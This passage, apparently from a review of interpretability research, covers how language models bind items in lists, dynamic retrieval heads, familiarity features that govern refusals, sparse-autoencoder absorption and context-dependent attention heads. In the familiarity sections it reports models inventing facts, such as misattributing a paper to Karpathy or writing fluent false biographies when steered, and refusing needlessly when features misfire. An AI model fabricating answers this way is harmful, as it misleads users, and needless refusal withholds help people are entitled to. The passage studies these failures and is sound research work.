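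"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the swap might have transferred a finished answer instead of a pointer. To tell these apart, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that appears nowhere in the first. A finished answer would still produce "cod", but a pointer would fail because the first prompt contains no "cod" to retrieve. The model did not answer "cod" when they made the swap at the usual layer, but it did when they made the swap one layer later, after retrieval. The later result shows that the model can output a word missing from its text, so the swap at the earlier layer must have transferred a pointer.

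The reflexive mechanism also fails when the item it points to is not in the text. This never happens in an ordinary prompt, because the pointer comes from an item in the same text.

### What happens in the middle of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the swaps on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used two tasks for all nine models, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians and their instruments. For two of the models, they added eight more tasks, including questions about chemistry experiments and Python dictionaries. The same pattern appeared across models and tasks.

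In lists of 20 groups of linked items, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the swapped signal indicated the first or last group. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many other answers came from nearby groups, so a signal for the tenth group might produce the item from the ninth or twelfth.

The lexical and reflexive signals were much sharper, each raising the logit of a single item, and they dominated in the middle of the list. Their relative influence depended on word order, as the limits of attention would predict. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last. When the answer was in the middle of a group of three, the question named the items on both sides of it, and both mechanisms contributed.

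The 20% figure is not a success rate, because the swap makes the mechanisms compete, and an accurate positional signal could go unused if another signal were stronger. But two other results suggest that the positional signal itself is often wrong in the middle of the list. Linear probes could easily identify the first and last groups from the model's activity but confused the middle ones, especially in longer lists. In other swaps, the lexical or reflexive signal referred to a word missing from the first prompt. The model then relied on position, and its answers were scattered around the group that the positional signal indicated.

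A model can still retrieve the right item from the middle of a list, because the lexical and reflexive signals correct the positional one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged swaps so that the positional signal and either the lexical or the reflexive signal indicated the same answer, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave that answer.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found two of these signals inside individual attention heads. A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of nine objects in boxes. In heads that often attended to the correct box, they found two or three dimensions that encode an object-box pair's place in the list and nine or ten that encode the object's identity. Swapping either part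 of the key vectors between two boxes moved some of the attention from one box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. Changing random dimensions had almost no effect.

### The combined model

Following a general method for combining causal models, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote one formula for all three mechanisms. The score of the item in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

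Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate, and the weights $w$ come from fitting the formula to data. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each support exactly one group.

The positional signal is a bell curve centred on $i_P$ with width $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 1, the group next to the centre gets 61% as much support as the centre. If $\sigma$ is 3, it gets 95% as much, and the peak is a third as high. A wide curve gives a weak signal that barely distinguishes one group from its neighbours. The fitted curve was narrow for positions at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

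To fit the formula, the researchers made 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 possible combinations of the three group numbers and averaged the model's output probabilities for each combination. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and half of the rest for the final test. They scored the match by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task:

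| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a single sharp peak | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

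The older account, in which the model always selects the group at the indicated position, matched the real outputs less well than assigning every group the same probability. It assigns all the probability to one group, so it scores badly whenever the model picks a neighbour or uses another signal. Even with the other two mechanisms included, replacing the bell curve with a sharp peak lowered the similarity to about 0.85.

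The 95% agreement that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report is this similarity score, not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. The score compares averages over many swaps, so it gives little information about how well the formula would predict the answer to a single prompt. The formula also seems to fit other cases, with scores of 0.92 to 0.95 on a sports task and in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Longer texts and harder wordings

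Lists with more groups are also longer, so length alone could have caused the failure in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by adding filler sentences to lists of 3 to 19 groups until they were as long as a list of 20. The results depended mostly on the number of groups, not the length of the text. Varying the wording of each clause, such as "was left in" instead of "is stored in", made no difference.

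The researchers also tested much more filler, with up to 500 tokens of irrelevant sentences between neighbouring groups, or about 10,000 in total. The mechanisms changed little even when the text became ten times longer, but with the most filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information at either end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) instead derives the effect from the transformer architecture and argues that it exists before training begins. Both explanations could be partly right.

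The effect of position on whole models has become much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, note that GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle. They placed one relevant document at five positions among 20 and compared the best position with the worst. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, and it was even smaller for models that reasoned at length before answering. But the other documents were unrelated to the question, so the test was easier in that respect than picking one link out of 20 similar ones.

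Wording can also cause failures in very short texts. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The token "food" has to encode two links at once. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance when asked to name the right object, and several much larger models often failed too, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. When each link had its own sentence, most models were almost perfect.

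In Qwen3-32B, Bogdan and Lindsey also found that the tokens describing one character carry information about the previous character. The model uses this information to determine who came after whom, but not to answer the question of which character is tall. A probe can read the answer to that question from these tokens, but replacing their activity doesn't change the model's answer.

Sometimes a text changes the links after stating them. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) told models what three boxes contained, then instructed them to swap the contents of two boxes. The models kept the original links and redirected the search when asked a question, rather than rewriting the whole list after the swap. In Gemma 2 9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads alone answered 89% of these questions correctly,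 compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads.

### Copying heads that change with every token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied the attention heads that copy retrieved words to the output. They inserted a sentence (the "needle") into a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. They scored each head by how often it attended most strongly to the needle token that the model was about to write. In every model they tested, only about 3 to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, and they called these retrieval heads. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads severely damaged retrieval, while disabling random heads did far less harm.

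This procedure gives one fixed list of heads per model, although Wu and colleagues had already found that some heads' activity depends on the context. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, 12 heads were active in every context they tried, while weaker heads were active only for certain words and contexts.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, measured this variation token by token in five models. Their needle was a random string of characters, so the models could not have memorised it. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied from the needle at each step, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Roughly 6 of the 13 heads stayed the same from one token to the next, an overlap of 0.28 (the number of shared heads divided by the number in at least one of the two sets). Across the five models, this overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.51.

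In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between the active heads and the 20 highest-ranked heads on a fixed list was 0.35, out of a possible 0.65 with 13 active heads. This means that about 8 or 9 of the heads active in a typical step were on the list, and the list missed about a third of them. More than half of the listed heads were idle.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the changing heads matter by running the model once for each token, noting which heads were copying, then disabling those heads and generating the token again. Retrieval failed almost completely. Disabling a similar number of heads from the fixed list impaired it much less. When they disabled 20 of the active heads in a 5,000-token text, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though several heads from the fixed list became active in their place.

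This comparison favours the changing heads, because the researchers chose them after seeing which heads were copying the right token. It shows that the fixed list can't replace them, not that the list is useless. In a more practical test on questions that required combining facts, a probe predicted which five heads to use at each step, and those heads selected the passages the model could read. Compared with using five fixed heads, this raised the answer score of Llama 3.1 8B from 51.0 to 55.9 out of 100. Three other models gained less than two points, and Llama 3.2 3B did worse.

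A fixed list of retrieval heads describes average behaviour over the texts that researchers used to make it. Such a list can be good enough for some purposes. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving how models handle long texts, uses a fixed set of heads because the set works well across different subjects and tasks. But the list is a poor basis for deciding which heads can be removed from a model, since a head that scores low on average may be essential for a particular token. Which heads matter also depends on the language of the text. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that some retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B are specific to one language.

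### Why short lists were misleading

According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the studies that found the positional account sufficient used only two or three groups and asked only about the last item in a group. Two other studies used seven groups and also found a positional mechanism, but it reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, which suggested that the account was incomplete.

A list of two groups has no middle, so every question is about the first or last group, where the positional mechanism works best. The studies were right about the inputs they tested, but it was a mistake to assume that the same mechanism would be enough for longer lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found its limits by separately varying the number of groups (from 3 to 20), the group's position in the list, and the answer's position within the group. They tested only models released in 2024 and lists of at most 20 groups,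 so their results may not apply to newer models or longer lists.

Some studies still use short lists. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026) tests whether a model labels each pair with an identifier and answers by matching the label. Each prompt contains only two pairs, so the results can show whether such labels exist but not whether they still work in the middle of a longer list.

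## Internal detectors that miss or misfire

Some features only detect whether the input has a certain property, such as a familiar name or a word that starts with S. This is simpler than finding an answer in a text, but such a detector can still miss the property or activate when it is absent. Researchers often use tests that reveal only one of these errors.

### Precision, recall and the strongest examples

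Rai and colleagues measured precision and recall for components that promote tokens, but both measures also apply to detectors. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is how often it activates when the property is present.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 words in a text start with S. A feature is active on 400 words, and 360 of those start with S. Its precision is 360/400, or 90%, and its recall is 360/500, or 72%.

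Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. However long this list is, it can't include any of the 140 misses, because it contains only words that activate the feature. The label therefore looks perfect if the 20 strongest examples all start with S. The list probably also makes precision look higher than it is, because false activations are often weak. To measure recall, researchers have to check how many of the words that begin with S activate the feature.

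Precision also depends on the mix of inputs. This feature activates wrongly on 40 of the 9,500 other words, or 0.42%. In a text where only 100 of 10,000 words start with S, the same error rates would give 72 correct activations and about 42 false ones, so precision would fall to 63%.

### A default refusal and the names that cancel it

Researchers studying invented answers have looked most closely at the detector that recognises familiar names. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model had no information about. When they presented the question as a plain sentence to complete, the model continued with "Pickleball", a natural guess since such a sentence usually ends with a sport. In the chat format, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a person.

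The refusal comes from "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever the model replies to a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". If the "known" features fail to activate when they should, the model refuses needlessly, and if they activate when they shouldn't, it invents an answer.

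Lindsey and colleagues traced one such invention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the familiarity features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When the researchers strongly inhibited them, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. The model had also refused to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of the research team, whose name activated none of the "known answer" features, but it invented one when the researchers turned those features on.

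The familiarity features activated correctly for Karpathy if their function is to mark names that occur often in the training data, but misfired if it is to mark questions the model can answer. They seem to respond to the name, but the rest of the mechanism uses them as evidence that the model knows the answer. This works as a heuristic because a model has usually learned some facts about a name it has often encountered, but those facts may not include the one needed to answer the question.

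Other interventions gave mixed support. Boosting the familiarity features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess, and inhibiting them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, which Lindsey and colleagues think means they found only part of the mechanism. They examined only a handful of names, too few to estimate precision or recall.

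### Searching for familiarity features

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had searched for such features systematically in Google's Gemma 2 models. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model to complete facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for known names was

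$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group on which the feature is active. For a detector of known names, this is its recall minus its rate of false activation. A feature active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. To find general detectors, Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by its worst result across the four types of name and kept the feature with the highest such score. They did the same for unknown names.

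The chosen features responded as their labels suggest on many examples. The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men", and it was active more often on songs released after the model's training data ended. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) later measured how well the features separated known from unknown names, using 800 names that had played no part in choosing the features. They used the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random case with the property higher than a random case without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The known-name feature scored 0.874 and the unknown-name feature 0.745. The unknown-name feature therefore ranks about one pair in four wrongly, which makes it a useful indicator but far from a reliable detector.

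When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature's direction to the residual stream in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding these directions also changed how much later attention heads attended to the name, which is how those heads normally retrieve facts about it.

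### Whether the model uses these features

Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. An intervention of that size could trigger processes that the feature never influences in ordinary use. Che and Li reproduced the effect on 400 questions about unknown names, where steering raised refusals from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, on the last token of the name only, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value that the original steering reaches, which is above its natural range, raised refusals by 12 points.

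They also ran interchange interventions on 148 pairs of questions, one with a known name and one with an unknown name. The model refused 27.7 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from the unknown name to the known one reproduced about 12% of this gap, and copying it the other way removed 7%. For the known-name feature, the same swaps reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

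Another test compared common names with rare aliases, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. The model answered correctly 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used the common name. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The information behind the gain was therefore present at that token but not in this feature.

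These results weaken the claim that the two features normally control refusals, but they don't rule it out. Che and Li changed the signal at only one token, and a model may hold the same information in several places. In a control experiment on a direction for refusing instructions, removing the signal at one token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, compared with 45 when it was removed from every layer and position. This may be why Ferrando and colleagues found a large drop in refusals when they removed the unknown-name direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream. But setting the control direction to a natural value at one token raised refusals by 29 points, so the single-token method can detect an effect of that kind.

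### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Newer studies confirm that familiarity is easy to read from a model's activity but is much less informative about the answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. Before the model wrote anything, the concentration of its MLP activity separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every size.

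The answers were much worse. Brzezinka asked each model five times about each of 42 famous athletes and counted an athlete as correct only if all five answers were. The smallest model got none right and the largest got 19. The marking was strict, and some answers failed because they were cut off. More lenient marking raised the totals to 6 and 33. Only two of the 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes were refusals. The signal is present and accurate, but nothing later in the model seems to turn it into a refusal, which would make it an unused value in the terms of the first section.

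*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended the comparison to twelve models from four families. Probes could separate real from invented names in all four families, but only one model, Gemma-4-12B, refused to answer. The largest models of the other three families each gave 1,600 answers with no refusals. Gemma-4-12B refused 52 to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities, so its refusals depend on the type of question as well as on familiarity.

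Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B along the average difference between its activations for famous and unfamiliar athletes. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about unfamiliar ones from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies instead. Pushes of the same size in random directions produced no refusals and garbled the text. The strongest push was about 39% of the length of the residual stream, much smaller than the one Ferrando and colleagues used, but Brzezinka applied it at every position while the model was writing. Brzezinka acknowledges that this shows the direction can control refusals, not that the model's internal familiarity signal normally does.

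Part of the apparent familiarity may also come from spelling. A classifier given only the sequences of letters in each name told real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for the probes on the models' activity.

### Words that a feature skips

The tool that researchers use to define a feature can also cause a miss. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that mark a word's first letter. One feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, close to the 0.80 that the invented feature at the start of this section would score. But the feature did not activate on "short", a word the model could spell.

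On the word "short", the main S feature was inactive, and a feature that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. This feature's direction overlapped only slightly with the direction for S, about a fifth as much as the main S feature's did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of information about the letter. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature did, but had no significant effect once the researchers removed the S component from its direction. They call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

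Sparse training encourages absorption. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's activity $x$ while keeping few features active, for example by minimising

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active features})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the price of each active feature. Let $u$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $v$ its direction for "short", so that the activity on the word is $u + v$. An autoencoder with separate features for $u$ and $v$ reconstructs it exactly at a cost of $2\lambda$. If the "short" feature instead has the direction $u + v$, the reconstruction is just as exact and costs only $\lambda$, provided that the S feature stays silent. The S feature is still useful for other words, so the result is a general detector with holes in it.

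This happens because the properties are nested, since every instance of "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with artificial data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one and still recovered the two unrelated features.

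The miss on "short" is therefore a fault in the autoencoder's description, not in the model. A linear probe trained on the same activity classified the word correctly, and no autoencoder matched the probes' overall accuracy. Changing the sparsity mostly traded precision against recall, and the sparsest autoencoders tended to have high precision and low recall. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where a single feature clearly takes over.

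Familiar names are nested in the same way, since every mention of Michael Jordan is a mention of a known entity. A feature for Jordan could absorb part of the general familiarity feature, which would then fail to activate on some of the most famous names. Che and Li did not test for absorption, but they did check whether the autoencoder was the problem by working without one, using the average difference between the model's activity on known and unknown names. In Gemma 2 2B, copying this signal from the known name to the unknown one removed 61% of the gap in refusals, far more than either single feature had. Copying it the other way reproduced only 27% of the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first change removed only 7% and the second reproduced 89%. The single features seem to have captured only part of what these models represent about familiarity, and absorption is just one possible reason.

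Later work has found other ways autoencoder features can mislead. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features, so a gap in one may not appear in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that several features had a shared role that showed up only when they were steered together, because when one was steered alone, the others compensated.

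### One neuron, three labels

Researchers had found problems with labelling units by their strongest examples before sparse autoencoders became popular. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied a 2018 Google language model that represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, which the paper calls neurons. In questions from Quora, the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the highest-scoring sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or bag.

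The neuron computed the same thing each time, but its label changed because each dataset covers a small part of the language, and the highest-scoring sentences in each come from a different region of the model's vector space. Sentences close together in that space tend to be similar, so the top ten will often share a theme even if the neuron doesn't represent it. In a control that supports this explanation, two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 82% of randomly chosen directions, about the same as the 80% for the neurons they examined, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. A clear theme is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to detect it.

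Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a consistent meaning. For each neuron, they sorted sentences into five groups by the neuron's activity and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The frequency moved in the same direction in all four datasets for only 1.6% of pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance. They recommend testing any label on several datasets.

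Sparse autoencoders produce features that are often easier to label than single neurons, but the labels still usually come from the examples that activate a feature most strongly. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* warns that such a label may describe when a feature is active without describing how changing the feature affects the model's output.

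## How context changes what a component does

A component's weights are the same for every prompt, but its effect on the answer can change with the instruction. An attention head compares vectors in the residual stream, and earlier layers have already added information about the instruction to those vectors. If the facts in the prompt stay the same but the question changes, the head may attend to a different fact.

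Later components can also react differently to the same output, depending on the rest of the stream. For example, suppose an MLP neuron outputs zero when the match $r \cdot k$ is negative and outputs the match itself when it is positive. A head's output raises the match by 1. If the rest of the stream gives a match of −3, the neuron still outputs zero. If the rest gives 2, the neuron's output rises from 2 to 3.

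Few attention heads seem to perform only one operation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by operation, such as copying or continuing a repeated sequence. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the attention, excluding attention to "sink" positions, which heads attend to when there is nothing to retrieve. These are totals over many texts, so a head might mix operations all the time or switch between them. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a head that lowers the score of the right answer on two tasks about rules but raises it when the task is to give a word's opposite. Context can also change which components take part. Lin and colleagues saw retrieval heads change from token to token, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits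 in Language Models* (2026) sorts IOI prompts into families with different circuits.

### Influence and importance

The most direct test changes the question but not the facts. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told models whether a small graph had a one-way connection, called an edge, from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. The points had invented names such as "Pibepaka". The researchers then asked either whether A→B and B→C were both present, which would make a path from A to C, or whether the direct edge A→C was present. They used graphs for which the two questions have opposite answers.

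In each model, Mohapatra and Bassett followed three attention heads, labelled H1 to H3 in order of depth, and the whole residual stream at a later layer. They measured two things at the last position of the prompt. The influence of site $i$ on a later site $j$ is the response at $j$ per unit of change at $i$:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the activity at site $j$ after pushing site $i$ by $+\delta$ and by $-\delta$. Pushes and activity are measured along the direction at each site that best reflects the difference between the two instructions, in standard deviations of normal activity along that direction. With $\delta = 2$, the two pushes are four units apart. If they leave H3 at +0.0476 and −0.0476, the influence is 0.0952 / 4 = 0.0238. Everything between the two sites runs as usual, so influence includes indirect effects through other components.

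The importance of a site is the loss in the answer's margin when its activity is replaced:

$$P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

The margin $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and $m_i^{\text{replace}}$ is the margin after replacing the site's activity with its average. A head can strongly influence a later head and still have little importance, for example if the later head's output doesn't affect the answer.

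### The same facts under two instructions

Influence changed with the question in all five models that Mohapatra and Bassett tested: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1. These are the values for H1 in Falcon-H1-1.5B:

| Influence of H1 on | "Are both path edges present?" | "Is the direct edge present?" |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

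When the instruction changed, H1's influence on H3 more than doubled, its influence on the later stream fell, and its influence on H2 changed sign and fell to nearly zero. But all these effects were small. A push of one standard deviation at H1 moved H3 by about 1% of a standard deviation under one instruction and about 2% under the other. In the other four models, the largest changes involved H2.

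Mohapatra and Bassett also asked whether influence changes more than importance does. They listed the six influence values for each instruction, treated the two lists as vectors, and calculated the angle between them. They did the same for the four importance values. The angle is zero if all the values grow or shrink in the same proportion, and it widens as their relative sizes change. In the four models they compared, the angle was larger for influence than for importance, by 30° in Gemma, 14° in Llama, 12° in Qwen and 0.8° in Falcon-H1-7B.

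This comparison is weak because one value dominates the importance list. Replacing the whole residual stream at a late layer removes far more information than replacing one head, so the stream's importance made up at least 97.8% of the list's squared length. Changes in the other entries can therefore hardly rotate the list. In Gemma, the importance of the later stream fell from 8.04 logits to 3.31 when the question changed, but the list rotated by only 4°. When Mohapatra and Bassett left the residual stream out, influence rotated more than importance in Qwen and Llama and less in Gemma and Falcon-H1-7B, but none of the four differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment gives good evidence that influence depends on the instruction, but not that it depends on the instruction more than importance does.

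Three heads per model is also a very small sample, since Gemma-2-9B has 672 heads and Qwen3-14B has 1,600. For the four larger models, Mohapatra and Bassett started from heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones, then chose a trio in which at least two heads contributed to the answer. Such heads may be unusually sensitive to the question. The confidence intervals cover variation between sets of invented names but not between choices of heads.

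Rewording a task seems to change what a component does less than switching to a different task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that only give examples of it. On average, 73% of the attention heads that represent a task were the same for both kinds of prompt, and these shared heads produced the same outputs for both.

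### Switching the task from inside

An instruction changes the text as well as the model's internal state, so Mohapatra and Bassett next changed the state alone. They numbered the facts and asked Gemma and Qwen either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. They averaged the difference between the residual streams for these two questions. Then, while the model processed a question about Fact 1, they added this average before layer 12, at the position of the number and every later position.

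Both models then answered as if the question had been about the other fact. They switched answers on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers, and kept the right answer on the other 512, where both facts required the same one. Random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers. In Gemma, the average margin in favor of the answer to the written question fell from +8.99 to −8.97 logits.

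The edit also switched which fact the heads responded to. Mohapatra and Bassett measured a head's response to a fact as the squared distance between its outputs on two prompts that differed only in whether that fact was present. In Gemma, H3's response to Fact 1 fell from 16.4 to 0.14 after the edit, while its response to Fact 2 rose from 0.21 to 16.7. They measured every head this way. On a scale where 1 is a complete shift from one fact to the other, the median head in the last third of the layers scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen after the edit. The pattern of influence between the four sites also moved most of the way to the pattern for an ordinary question about Fact 2.

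No single head controlled the switch. Mohapatra and Bassett found that restoring H2 or H3 to its pre-edit output reversed between 0.6% and 1.6% of the change in the answer's margin. The heads respond to the change of task, but each one contributes very little to the answer.

Whether H3 changed its job depends on how we define the target function $f$. Defining $f$ as the state of whichever fact the question asks about fits these results better, and it makes $f$ depend on the instruction as well as the facts. Under this definition, H3 does the same job in both cases, and the edit changes only one of its inputs. If we instead define $f$ as the state of Fact 1, H3 carries that state under one instruction and fails almost completely under the other.

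### Predicting how a later head will respond

If context changes how one head affects another, knowing the context should improve predictions of that effect. Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2 along two directions, one for each fact, and recorded the full change $a_k$ in H2's output and the resulting change $b_k$ in H3's. From these they built a response map, a matrix that converts any change at H2 into a predicted change at H3:

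$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{b_k a_k^{\top}}{\lVert a_k \rVert^2}$$

They made one map for each prompt before the internal edit and another after it. They then replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt in which one fact was different, and compared H3's real response with two predictions. One prediction used the map for the current state and the other used the average of the two maps. These are the mean squared errors:

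| Prediction | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| H3 does not change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current state | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Using the right map cut the error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen. The first row suggests that the gain was small in Qwen because the maps there describe the link between these two heads poorly. Compared with predicting no change, the right map removed 82% of the error in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. One possible reason is that a map ignores any part of the change at H2 that lies outside its two directions. Another is that H3's response in Qwen may not be proportional to the change at H2. Context probably does matter in Qwen, since the internal edit redirected its heads almost as thoroughly as Gemma's.

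The method also can't yet forecast what a head will do on a new prompt, because each map comes from measurements on the same prompt it is used to predict. Mohapatra and Bassett leave testing on new prompts to future work.

A last experiment changed the facts but kept the instruction and the push the same. The question was whether two edges were both present. The first edge was always absent, so the answer was always "false", but adding that edge would change the answer only if the second edge was present. Mohapatra and Bassett used versions of Gemma and Qwen that they had trained further on graph questions, and added to H2 the change that normally signals the first edge. The squared response in H3 was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the second edge was present as when it was absent. After adjustment for random pushes, however, Gemma showed this pattern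 for only one of the two edges and a slight reversal for the other.

### What a head does on average

For these experiments, researchers must choose a task and which heads to study. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, instead compare every head with its own average behaviour on ordinary text. They predict what a head would add to the residual stream if it treated each word in its usual way, and treat the difference between that prediction and its real output as the head's computation for that particular context.

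The prediction starts from two averages over a large body of text. $W_{st}$ is the attention that the head pays from a token $s$ to a token $t$ when both are present, and $\mu_t$ is the vector that it usually copies from $t$. For a new text $X$, the method rescales the average attention so that it adds up to 1 and combines the usual vectors in those proportions:

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_{t \in X} \hat{A}_t\, \mu_t$$

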